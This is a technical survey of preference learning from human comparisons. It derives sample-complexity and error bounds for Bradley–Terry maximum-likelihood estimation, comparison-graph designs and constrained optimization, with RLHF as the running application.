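# Learning Preference Weights and Constraints from Human Feedback: Estimators, Sample Complexity and Guarantees for the Resulting Optimum

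## The problem and what a guarantee means

Preference learning uses samples of people's judgements to estimate what they want. Designers of an AI system can often list the things that matter in a decision without knowing how much weight each one should get, or how far the system may go on one of them before people object. They can estimate these weights and limits from collected judgements, then have the system optimize using the estimates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots toward answers that people like, works this way. People compare responses, developers fit a scoring function (the reward model) to the comparisons, and further training steers the language model toward high-scoring responses.

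The fitted weights and constraints always contain some error, but the optimizer treats them as exact. The theory therefore has to establish both how many judgements are needed for an estimate of a given quality and how good a choice the optimizer makes with that estimate.

### Unknown weights and unknown limits

Suppose that every option comes with a list of measured numbers, its features, which form a vector $v$. If people value an option by adding up its features with preference weights $w$, the task is

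$$\max_{v}\; w\cdot v, \qquad w \text{ unknown},$$

where $w\cdot v$ is the sum $w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots$ Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, take route planning as an example. A map service can score a route for scenery, traffic and road surface, but each user weighs these differently and the weights are hidden.

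In the other problem the objective is known and the limit is missing:

$$\max_{v}\; r\cdot v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi\cdot v\le\tau, \qquad \phi \text{ and } \tau \text{ unknown}.$$

Here $r$ is a known vector, $\phi$ is the constraint parameter and $\tau$ is the threshold. The options that satisfy the true constraint form the feasible set. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a manufacturer who wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe, but has to bake the cookie and run tastings to find out whether customers like it, and tastings are expensive.

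Turning the limit into a penalty could reduce this problem to the earlier one. Lindner and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator and found that the right penalty size changed with the task and the road. When three vehicles blocked the road, the penalized controller kept its speed and headed through them, while the constrained controller stopped. In some settings, more is unknown. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and its threshold as unknown, and in RLHF the objective is usually unknown too.

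An option can be a single object, but often it is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions or, for a language model, prompts to responses. A policy's feature vector is an average over what the policy produces. Nobody picks a language model's features by hand. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model typically uses a summary of the network's internal state as its features and learns one weight per entry, which gives 768 weights for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

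### Why people compare or approve

Preference weights have to be estimated when users cannot state them directly, for example as 3 for scenery, 2 for traffic and 1 for road surface. Shao and colleagues doubt that people can do this, especially for decisions that unfold over many steps, and experiments on simpler judgements support them. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site with 100 people each. Some participants gave numbers, while others saw the same questions in pairs and said which answer was larger. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. Direct comparison had the lower error in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, it had an error of 17% and a median time of 84 seconds, against 46% and 305 seconds for giving numbers.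 For spelling mistakes in a paragraph, the advantage was slight, with errors of 40% and 46%.

However, a comparison carries only one bit, and Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons work better than ratings when their noise is low enough, which has to be checked for each task. Ratings have a different defect when the goal is to find the best option, because good items cluster at the top of the scale. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that this coarseness makes ratings less sample-efficient than comparisons for fine-grained ranking, even when nobody makes a mistake. But ratings provide an absolute level, which comparisons lack. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) argue for collecting both, and find that the mixture can outperform either kind alone on a fixed budget when the order of the top items matters most.

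Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a more fundamental objection to comparisons. Correcting a medical error and improving a phrase each count as one win, so wins alone cannot determine which improvement a model should prioritise. They collected over 25,000 answers from five labellers about how much they would pay for the better response, and the labellers reported that this took only 6–10% longer. People can evidently give usable numbers when the unit is familiar. Most of the theory still uses comparisons, and infers strength of preference by assuming a link between how much better an option is and how often people choose it.

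### From answers to numbers

The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers option $a$ to option $b$ the logistic function of the difference of their values:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot v_a-w\cdot v_b)}}.$$

When two options have equal value, the judge picks either one with probability 50%. The judge picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. Multiplying $w$ by ten doesn't change which option is best, but it makes the judge far more consistent, so the direction of $w$ represents the judge's preferences and its length determines how noisy the choices are. The formula depends only on differences in value. Adding a constant to every value therefore changes no probability, so comparisons alone cannot determine an absolute threshold.

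The standard estimator is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the $w$ under which the observed answers are most probable. With linear values, it can be computed by logistic regression on feature differences.

Shao and colleagues instead use a judge who never errs but answers "indistinguishable" when two policies differ by no more than a small margin. The choice of judge affects how many samples are needed, because repeating a question reduces the effect of random error but can't reveal a difference within the margin.

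To learn a limit, it is natural to ask whether a single option is acceptable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes such judgements as critiques. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine three one-bit questions about a model's behaviour: which of two samples is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether one sample meets the harmlessness limit. They model the last answer as a comparison with an imaginary sample exactly on the limit. Lindner and colleagues' basic setting uses richer feedback, a noisy measurement of $\phi\cdot v$ itself, though their driving experiment uses yes-or-no answers.

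Data can be offline, meaning a fixed batch collected beforehand, or interactive, meaning the algorithm picks each question based on earlier answers. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a fixed batch of response pairs drawn from a reference policy. This is the starting policy, and a penalty discourages the optimized policy from moving far from it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead has the algorithm look for informative pairs.

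Interactive learning under a constraint raises the question of whether the constraint may be violated during learning. Lindner and colleagues evaluate controllers in simulation, where an unsafe one does no harm, so only the final recommendation has to satisfy the constraint. Chen and colleagues require every policy that runs during training to satisfy it. They need a starting policy already known to be safe, and their bound on the number of human answers grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}+d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$, up to logarithmic factors, for accuracy $\varepsilon$ and $d$ policy parameters. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the $\varepsilon^{-8}$ term by 256. This is an upper bound for one method, and the number of answers needed may be much lower.

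### What a theorem may bound

Feedback is random, so any finite sample may be unrepresentative. Guarantees therefore take an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ form. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is a number $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ such that with at least $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ samples, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The smallest such $N$ is the sample complexity. With $\delta=0.05$, the error would exceed $\varepsilon$ in at most about one in twenty repetitions of the whole data collection. This does not mean that 95% of a model's responses are good.

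"Error" can stand for quite different quantities. Parameter error is the distance between the estimate $\hat w$ and the true $w$, or between $\hat\phi$ and $\phi$. Suboptimality is the loss in true value from acting on the estimate,

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat v)=w\cdot v^{*}-w\cdot\hat v,$$

where $v^*$ is the best option and $\hat v$ the one chosen with the learned parameters. When the objective is known, $r$ takes the place of $w$ and $v^*$ is the best permitted option. Constraint violation is the amount by which the choice breaks the true limit, $\max(0,\ \phi\cdot\hat v-\tau)$.

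A bound on parameter error does not by itself bound how far the chosen option falls short of the optimum. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the MLE converges in the directions that the data tested. They also construct cases in which the option that looks best under the MLE falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, however many samples there are.

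A choice with low suboptimality may still violate the constraints. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) therefore require a solution that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal and within $\varepsilon$ of feasible, both with probability $1-\delta$. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) bound only the probability of returning an unsafe model, and their algorithm may return "No Solution Found" instead. An algorithm that always returned this answer would satisfy the same guarantee, so evidence that the algorithm is useful is also needed. The guarantee also depends on a learned cost model to measure harm, so it is subject to that model's errors.

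The number of samples needed depends on whether the constraint may be violated by up to $\varepsilon$ or not at all. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, show that in sequential decision problems a constraint adds essentially no difficulty if small violations are acceptable, and that zero violation is inherently harder. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives the corresponding rates for learning by trial. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, and ignoring logarithmic factors, $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples suffice if small violations are allowed and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ if none are, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the constraint. Neither paper involves a human judge, so the extra samples are due to the strictness of the constraint alone.

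### A small example

For example, three car controllers might have these scores for speed and comfort: A (9, 2), B (6, 6) and C (2, 9). With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on comfort, the values are $2+7w$ for A, 6 for B and $9-7w$ for C, so B is best when $w$ is between 3/7 and 4/7. If the true weight is 0.5, any estimate from about 0.43 to 0.57 gives the right choice. An estimate of 0.6 selects A, whose true value is 5.5, half a point less than B's.

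If we instead drop the weights and maximize speed subject to comfort of at least 5, B is again the right choice, with speed 6. A learned comfort threshold of 6.1 excludes B, leaves only C, and cuts the speed to 2.

| True value | Learned value | Choice | Suboptimality | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight 0.5 | 0.56 | B | 0 | none possible |
| weight 0.5 | 0.60 | A | 0.5 | none possible |
| threshold 5 | 6.0 | B | 0 | 0 |
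| threshold 5 | 6.1 | C | 4 | 0 |
| threshold 5 | 1.9 | A | −3 | 3 |

In the weight problem, a small error can only swap options that are nearly tied, and as long as B is truly best, the loss is less than seven times the error in $w$. The loss from a threshold error has no such proportional bound. If the true limit had been 5.99 and the learned one 6.01, an error of 0.02 would still have reduced speed by 4 points. When the learned threshold is too lenient, the violation can never exceed the error in the threshold. However, suboptimality can then be negative, as in the last row, where the forbidden controller is faster than the best permitted one. That choice would satisfy a guarantee on suboptimality alone, even though it violates the constraint.

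The jump comes from having to pick one controller. Suppose instead that the car may draw a controller at random for each trip and the limit applies to average comfort. Under the true limit of 5, the best mixture uses B on three quarters of trips and A on the rest, for an average speed of 6.75. Under the learned limit of 6.1, it uses B on 29 out of 30 trips and C on the rest, for an average speed of 5.87. The loss falls from 4 to 0.88. Latham and Moharrami also constrain an average, and they point out that this doesn't guarantee anything about any single prompt or response.

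### Recurring assumptions

Most of the theorems rely on some version of these conditions:

- Linearity: some $w$ reproduces the true values exactly as $w\cdot v$, and some $\phi$ and $\tau$ reproduce the true limit.
- Known features: the features are fixed before the fitting starts and do not change along with the weights.
- A correct noise model: people's answers really follow Bradley–Terry, or whichever rule the estimator assumes.
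- Bounded parameters: features and weights stay below a known size, so that no answer is so predictable that it carries almost no information.
- Independent samples: one judgement's random error has no bearing on the next, with special treatment when the algorithm picks its questions adaptively.
- Coverage: the sampled feedback informs about the options that matter for the final choice, which takes more than a small chance of each one turning up in the data.

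## Estimating preference weights from noisy comparisons

To estimate the weights, the Bradley–Terry model needs only one vector and one bit from each comparison. For comparison $i$ between options $a$ and $b$, let $x_i=v_a-v_b$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the judge picks $a$ and 0 if the judge picks $b$. Writing $w^\star$ for the true weights, the model becomes

$$P(y_i=1)=s(w^\star\cdot x_i),\qquad s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

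### Fitting the weights

The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat w$ minimizes the average negative log-likelihood of the $n$ answers:

$$\ell(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\log\big(1+e^{w\cdot x_i}\big)-y_i\,w\cdot x_i\Big].$$

If people only ever compare one pair, the solution is a simple formula. When A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons, the estimated gap in value is $\log(30/10)\approx1.10$. With many pairs that share the same weights, a computer has to search for the minimum, and the derivatives of the loss show why this is easy:

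$$\nabla\ell(w)=\frac1n\sum_i\big(s(w\cdot x_i)-y_i\big)x_i,\qquad \nabla^2\ell(w)=\frac1n\sum_i s(w\cdot x_i)\big(1-s(w\cdot x_i)\big)\,x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

The gradient is a sum of prediction errors, each multiplied by the feature difference for that comparison. The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) gives the curvature of the loss. In any direction $u$, comparison $i$ contributes a positive number times $(u\cdot x_i)^2$ to the curvature, so the curvature is never negative and the loss is convex. Every local minimum is therefore global, and gradient descent can't get stuck at an inferior fit.

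A convex loss may have many minimizers, or none. For example, the three car controllers from the previous section have speed and comfort scores A (9, 2), B (6, 6) and C (2, 9). If both weights can vary freely and people compare only A with B, every $x_i$ is $(3,-4)$ or its negative, and the answers determine only $3w_1-4w_2$. Adding any multiple of $(4,3)$ to the weights leaves the likelihood unchanged but can reverse the order of B and C.

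If some $w$ scores the winner higher in every comparison, no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists, because scaling up that $w$ always raises the likelihood. If A had won all 40 comparisons, the estimated gap would be infinite. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by setting a maximum length for $w$.

Convexity also depends on fixed features. When the whole reward model is a neural network, the loss is generally not convex in the network's parameters. Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameters still minimize the expected loss, but the error bound they prove for smooth nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not shrink as $n$ grows. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove this term.

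### The error bound

The natural way to measure the error uses the data covariance

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top,\qquad \|u\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(u\cdot x_i)^2}.$$

Let $\Delta=\hat w-w^\star$. Then $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ is the root-mean-square error in the estimated value gaps over the compared pairs. Zhu and colleagues bound it by dividing the noise in the gradient by the curvature of the loss. The version below assumes that $\Sigma$ is invertible and that every permitted weight vector gives each option a value in $[-B,B]$, so the values of two options differ by at most $2B$.

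**Concentration of the gradient.** At the true weights, each prediction error $s(w^\star\cdot x_i)-y_i$ has mean zero and variance $p_i(1-p_i)\le\frac14$, where $p_i=s(w^\star\cdot x_i)$. The errors are independent, so they largely cancel. In the norm that matches $\Sigma$, the expected squared length of the gradient is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\ell(w^\star)\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i\;\le\;\frac{d}{4n}.$$

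Combining this average with a concentration inequality shows that the squared length is at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

**Curvature.** The factor $s(t)(1-s(t))$ in the Hessian equals $1/(2+e^{t}+e^{-t})$. It is ¼ at a tie and falls as the gap grows. Over all permitted weights it is at least

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}},$$

which means that the loss rises above its tangent at $w^\star$ by at least $\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$.

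**Division.** Since $\hat w$ minimizes the loss, $\ell(\hat w)\le\ell(w^\star)$. Combining this with the curvature bound gives

$$\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\;\le\;-\nabla\ell(w^\star)\cdot\Delta\;\le\;\|\nabla\ell(w^\star)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma .$$

Dividing both sides by $\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ and inserting the bound on the gradient yields, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

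$$\|\hat w-w^\star\|_\Sigma\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. Zhu and colleagues state a slightly more general result, which adds a small multiple of the identity to $\Sigma$ and so also covers data that leave some direction untested. Their lemma prints the curvature constant with $B$ in the exponents instead of $2B$, but their proof derives $2B$, because the two options can lie at opposite ends of the range.

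Solving for $n$ shows that $(d+\log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons suffice for an error of $\varepsilon$, up to a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, but raising the confidence takes few extra. For a reward model with 768 weights, cutting $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises $d+\log(1/\delta)$ from 771 to 775.

The same argument applies to comparisons between whole sequences of actions, with $x_i$ as the difference between the summed features of two sequences. The gap in value can then grow in proportion to the number of steps, which appears in the exponent in $\gamma$. A bound that is reasonable for single decisions can therefore become useless for long sequences.

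A small $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ also allows large errors in directions that the comparisons barely tested. Suppose that half of the car comparisons are A against B and half are B against C. Then $\Sigma$ has eigenvalue 24.5 in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, and 0.5 in the direction that raises both, so the same bound allows an error seven times as large in the second direction. This does little harm here, because the ratio of the weights decides which controller is best. In other problems the choice depends on a poorly tested direction, so the option that looks best under the MLE can be a bad one, as the next section explains.

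### The comparison graph

The role of $\Sigma$ is easiest to see when the options have no shared features and each of $d$ items simply has its own unknown value. Each $x_i$ then has one entry of $+1$, one of $-1$ and zeros elsewhere. The items and the compared pairs form a graph, with an edge for each pair, weighted by its share of the comparisons. The matrix $\Sigma$ is this graph's Laplacian, and

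$$\|u\|_\Sigma^2=\sum_{\text{pairs }j,k}(\text{share of comparisons on }j,k)\,(u_j-u_k)^2 .$$

The smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian is always zero, because adding a constant to every value changes no comparison. Requiring the values to sum to zero removes this ambiguity. The second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is positive exactly when the graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two items. With a connected graph and unlimited data, the values can be recovered exactly under models like Bradley–Terry. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that exact recovery fails for many graphs under a weaker assumption that constrains only the order of the choice probabilities.

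Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, asked how well any estimator could do. They studied the minimax error: the worst-case expected error, over all permitted true values, of the best possible estimator. Their result covers Bradley–Terry and also the Thurstone model, in which the noise is Gaussian. For a fixed $B$ and large enough $n$, the minimax error in the squared Laplacian norm is of order

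$$\frac{d}{n},$$

whatever the connected graph, and the MLE attains it. In squared Euclidean norm, which counts errors in all items' values equally, the MLE's error is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\lambda_2\,n},$$

and no choice of graph can bring the worst case below order $d^2/n$.

To prove the $d/n$ lower bound, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in a preprint of the same paper, construct a set of value vectors whose number grows exponentially with $d$. Any two vectors are at least a certain distance apart in the Laplacian norm but produce similar answers. Telling the vectors apart takes information of order $d$, and $n$ comparisons provide at most about $n$ times the squared distance. If the squared distance is well below $d/n$, every estimator will often confuse them.

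The published upper bounds on expected error contain the factor $\zeta^2/\gamma^2$, where the preprint had $\zeta/\gamma$. For Bradley–Terry with unit noise, the additional constant $\zeta$ equals $1/(4\gamma)$, so the published factor is $1/(16\gamma^4)$. As $B$ grows, this factor grows faster than the $1/\gamma^2$ in the squared bound of Zhu and colleagues, while the factor in the lower bound in the Laplacian norm, $1/\zeta=4\gamma$, shrinks. The upper and lower bounds therefore have the same dependence on $d$ and $n$, but they don't determine how the error depends on $B$.

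The choice of pairs can matter a great deal. The table compares four ways of spreading the same number of comparisons over ten items.

| Pairs compared, in equal shares | Distinct pairs | $\lambda_2$ | $d/\lambda_2$ | Sum of $1/\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 45 | 0.222 | 45 | 40.5 |
| One item against each of the others | 9 | 0.111 | 90 | 72.9 |
| All pairs within two groups of five, plus one link | 21 | 0.014 | 704 | 102.9 |
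| A chain: 1–2, 2–3, …, 9–10 | 9 | 0.011 | 919 | 148.5 |

The upper bound for the chain is about 20 times the bound for comparing every pair. In a chain, the estimated gap between items 1 and 10 is the sum of nine separately estimated gaps, so their errors accumulate. The two linked groups have a similar problem because all the information about how the groups compare comes from a single pair. Such data can arise when people mostly compare films within a genre.

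The factor of 20 probably overstates the chain's disadvantage, because $d/\lambda_2$ applies the worst direction's error to every direction. The last column instead sums $1/\lambda$ over the nonzero eigenvalues. Shah and colleagues prove that this sum, divided by $n$, gives the right order of error when people report the difference between two items as a noisy number, and they conjecture the same for comparisons. By that measure, the chain's error is 3.7 times that of comparing every pair. The gap still widens with more items, since the sum grows as $d^3$ for a chain and as $d^2$ for the complete graph.

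Comparing one item against each of the others, the single-hub design, uses only nine distinct pairs but achieves the optimal order of error. In simulations, as in the theory, the complete graph and the single-hub design had the lowest errors, while the chain and the two linked groups had the highest. Shah and colleagues also assigned each of 140 crowdworkers per task to one of five designs and asked them to judge circle areas, people's ages or distances between cities. The complete graph generally did best and the chain worst. All these designs are fixed in advance; a later section covers designs that adapt to earlier answers.

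### Comparisons and numeric scores

A numeric score seems to carry far more information than a one-bit comparison, so one might expect the error from scores to fall faster as data accumulate. Shah and colleagues find that it doesn't. Suppose that people score each of $d$ items $n/d$ times with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The average score of one item has variance $\sigma_c^2d/n$, and the total squared error over all items is

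$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d^2}{n}.$$

Spreading $n$ comparisons evenly over all pairs also gives an error of order $d^2/n$. (The paper's formal statement prints $d/n$ for both methods, but its main theorem implies $d^2/n$.) The better method therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how far apart the items are, not on the number of items or the budget. Because the bounds have unequal constants, they don't determine which method is better over a range of noise levels.

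Shah and colleagues (2016) report lower error for comparisons than for scores in six of seven crowdsourcing tasks, though the difference was sometimes slight. The error for distances between cities was 17% with comparisons and 20% with scores converted to comparisons. Scores did slightly better for rating advertising taglines, with 42% disagreement against 44% for comparisons. Comparisons were faster in every task.

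Shah and colleagues also fitted values to the responses of five randomly drawn workers at a time, for three tasks with known correct answers. The mean squared error for distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For musical pitch, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, the errors were almost equal, at 0.358 and 0.350, but comparisons ordered the items better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 against 0.13 for scores.

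### When preferences are strong

The curvature constant $\gamma$ can outweigh everything else in the bound. It is about 0.105 at $B=1$ and 0.0025 at $B=3$. The required sample size grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so increasing $B$ from 1 to 3 multiplies it by about 1,800. Shah and colleagues give 0.25 as an illustration for $B=1$, but that is the curvature at a tie, and their definition gives 0.105.

A few comparisons are enough to show which of two very different options is better, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate because the estimate depends on how often the weaker option wins, and it rarely does. When the options differ by 6, the weaker one wins about once in 400 comparisons.

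Even so, the factor of 1,800 is too pessimistic for large samples. For a single pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the better option wins. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 106 comparisons when the gap is 2 and about 4,500 when it is 6, which is 43 times as many. The proof gives the square of this factor because it combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible curvature, even though both depend on $p(1-p)$ and are small together. The large-sample variance that Zhu and colleagues derive for the MLE implies the smaller factor for many pairs as well, since the squared error $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ is of order at most $d/(\gamma n)$ for large enough $n$.

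This is still exponential in $B$ and treats every comparison as if it had the largest possible gap. Recent work does better by assuming that many comparisons are close. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) and *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (Chen and Mazumdar, 2026) study feature differences drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In the standard case, the value gap $w^\star\cdot x$ is also Gaussian, with standard deviation $R$, the length of $w^\star$. Gaps smaller than 1 then make up 26% of the comparisons at $R=3$ and 8% at $R=10$. This share falls roughly as $1/R$, not exponentially, so informative comparisons remain common.

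Chardon and colleagues proved that the MLE's error in the direction of $w^\star$ is of order $\sqrt{d/(Rn)}$, while its error in the length is at most of order $\sqrt{R^3d/n}$. Stronger preferences make the direction easier to learn and the length harder. Chen and Mazumdar tightened the bound on the total Euclidean error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{Rd}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{R^3}{n}}+\frac{R^2d}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed accuracy, tripling $R$ multiplies the sample size that any one of these terms requires by at most 27.

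Chen and Mazumdar conjecture that the last term is a real bias of the MLE, which tends to overestimate the length of $w^\star$. They support this with simulations and a calculation for the limit in which $d$ and $n$ grow together. They also construct a corrected estimator without this term and prove that no estimator can improve on its rate. Overestimating the length makes the judge look more consistent than they are, but it leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

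These results rest on the strong assumptions that the feature differences are independent Gaussian draws, the logistic model is exactly right, and $n$ is at least a constant times $Rd$. Below that sample size, a finite MLE usually does not exist. Real comparison data may not meet these assumptions. For example, if developers mostly pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's, close comparisons may be so rare that the exponential penalty returns.

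Another way to avoid exponential dependence on the reward range is to choose the comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes that one chatbot response often beats another almost every time, which under Bradley–Terry implies a very large reward gap and makes the usual guarantees vacuous. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the exponential dependence might be unavoidable in interactive RLHF. The paper disproves this with an algorithm that selects its comparisons as it learns. The guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm finds, so it does not improve the bound on $\hat w$ for a fixed batch of data.

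### Rankings of several options

Labellers often rank $K$ responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of all $K$ options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the options in ranked order have values $u_1,\dots,u_K$, the probability of the ranking is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{u_k}}{e^{u_k}+e^{u_{k+1}}+\dots+e^{u_K}}.$$

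The full MLE maximizes this product over all the rankings. OpenAI used a simpler method for InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF. It split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fit Bradley–Terry to them. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but they are not independent, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true weights. Their finite-sample bound is worse for the full MLE by a factor of $K^2$, which they attribute to a loose proof. In large samples, the full MLE has the smaller variance. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full MLE had lower error for both $K=4$ and $K=9$, with a larger advantage for $K=9$.

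Shah and colleagues analyse a judge who picks only the best of $m$ items. They find that for small fixed $m$ the error in the Laplacian norm is still of order $d/n$, and $m$ affects only the constant. They keep $m$ small because people struggle to compare many things at once, and they cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

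## From estimated weights to a near-optimal choice

The error bound for the MLE limits the average error in the estimated value gaps between the pairs of options that people compared. The optimizer then picks one option, which may hardly appear in those comparisons. How good that choice is depends on the errors in the estimated values of the chosen option and the best one.

### The 2ε lemma

Suppose that every option's estimated value is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Then $\hat v$, the option with the highest estimated value, is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best option $v^*$. The proof splits the loss into three parts:

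$$w^\star\cdot v^*-w^\star\cdot\hat v=\underbrace{(w^\star-\hat w)\cdot v^*}_{\le\,\varepsilon}+\underbrace{\hat w\cdot v^*-\hat w\cdot\hat v}_{\le\,0}+\underbrace{(\hat w-w^\star)\cdot\hat v}_{\le\,\varepsilon}\;\le\;2\varepsilon .$$

The middle part cannot be positive because $\hat v$ has the highest estimate. The bound is tight. If two options have true values 0.2 and 0, errors of 0.1 can bring both estimates to 0.1, and picking the worse option then loses 0.2 in true value. If the best option leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, the optimizer always picks it. With equal weights, car controller B leads A and C by 0.5, so the optimizer picks B whenever the value errors are below 0.25.

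Comparisons determine the values only up to a common additive constant, which does not affect the choice. If all the errors lie in an interval of width $s$, the same argument shows that the loss is at most $s$.

The lemma requires accuracy at every option because optimization tends to pick options whose estimates are too high. If 1,000 equally good options have estimates with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 0.32 on average.

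### From parameter error to value error

The MLE bound controls $\|\hat w-w^\star\|_\Sigma$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts this into a bound on the loss of the greedy choice $\hat v$:

$$w^\star\cdot(v^*-\hat v)\;\le\;(w^\star-\hat w)\cdot(v^*-\hat v)\;\le\;\|\hat w-w^\star\|_\Sigma\;\|v^*-\hat v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},\qquad \|u\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}.$$

The last factor is large when the data say little about the difference between $v^*$ and $\hat v$. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ comparisons test exactly this difference and the others are orthogonal to it. Then the factor equals $\sqrt{n/k}$, and the bound becomes

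$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac nk}=\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{k}} .$$

The total $n$ has cancelled. A million comparisons of other things do not reduce this bound if $k$ stays at 1.

One way to get a uniform $\varepsilon$ is to require that the data cover every direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is not too small. But Latham and Moharrami point out that when features have length at most 1 and response pairs come from the reference policy, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected covariance is at most $2/d$, which is 0.0026 for 768 features. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows at least as $d^2$, although one would expect $d$ from the MLE bound alone.

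### A greedy choice that never improves

Zhu and colleagues prove that rarely tested directions can cause an actual loss. Their counterexample has four options, true weights $w^\star=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$, and a fit restricted to weights that sum to zero and have length at most 2. People make $n$ comparisons, of which $n-1$ are between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and one is between $a_2$ and $a_3$.

| Option | Features | True value | Comparisons it appears in |
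|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

The best option, $a_4$, never appears in the comparisons. That alone is not a problem, because $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ in the same way that $a_1$ differs from $a_2$, and people have compared $a_1$ with $a_2$ many times. Those comparisons give a precise estimate of the second weight, but all the information about the first weight comes from the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$.

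Under Bradley–Terry, the worse option $a_2$ wins that comparison with probability 27%. If $a_2$ wins, a larger first weight always makes the data more probable, so the fitted weight rises until it reaches the length limit. For large $n$, the fitted weight is near 1.36, while the true weight is −1. The fitted values are about 1.46 for $a_1$, 1.36 for $a_2$, 0 for $a_3$ and 0.1 for $a_4$. The greedy choice is therefore $a_1$, which is worse than $a_4$ by 1. If $a_3$ wins instead, the fitted first weight has the right sign and the greedy choice loses at most 0.1.

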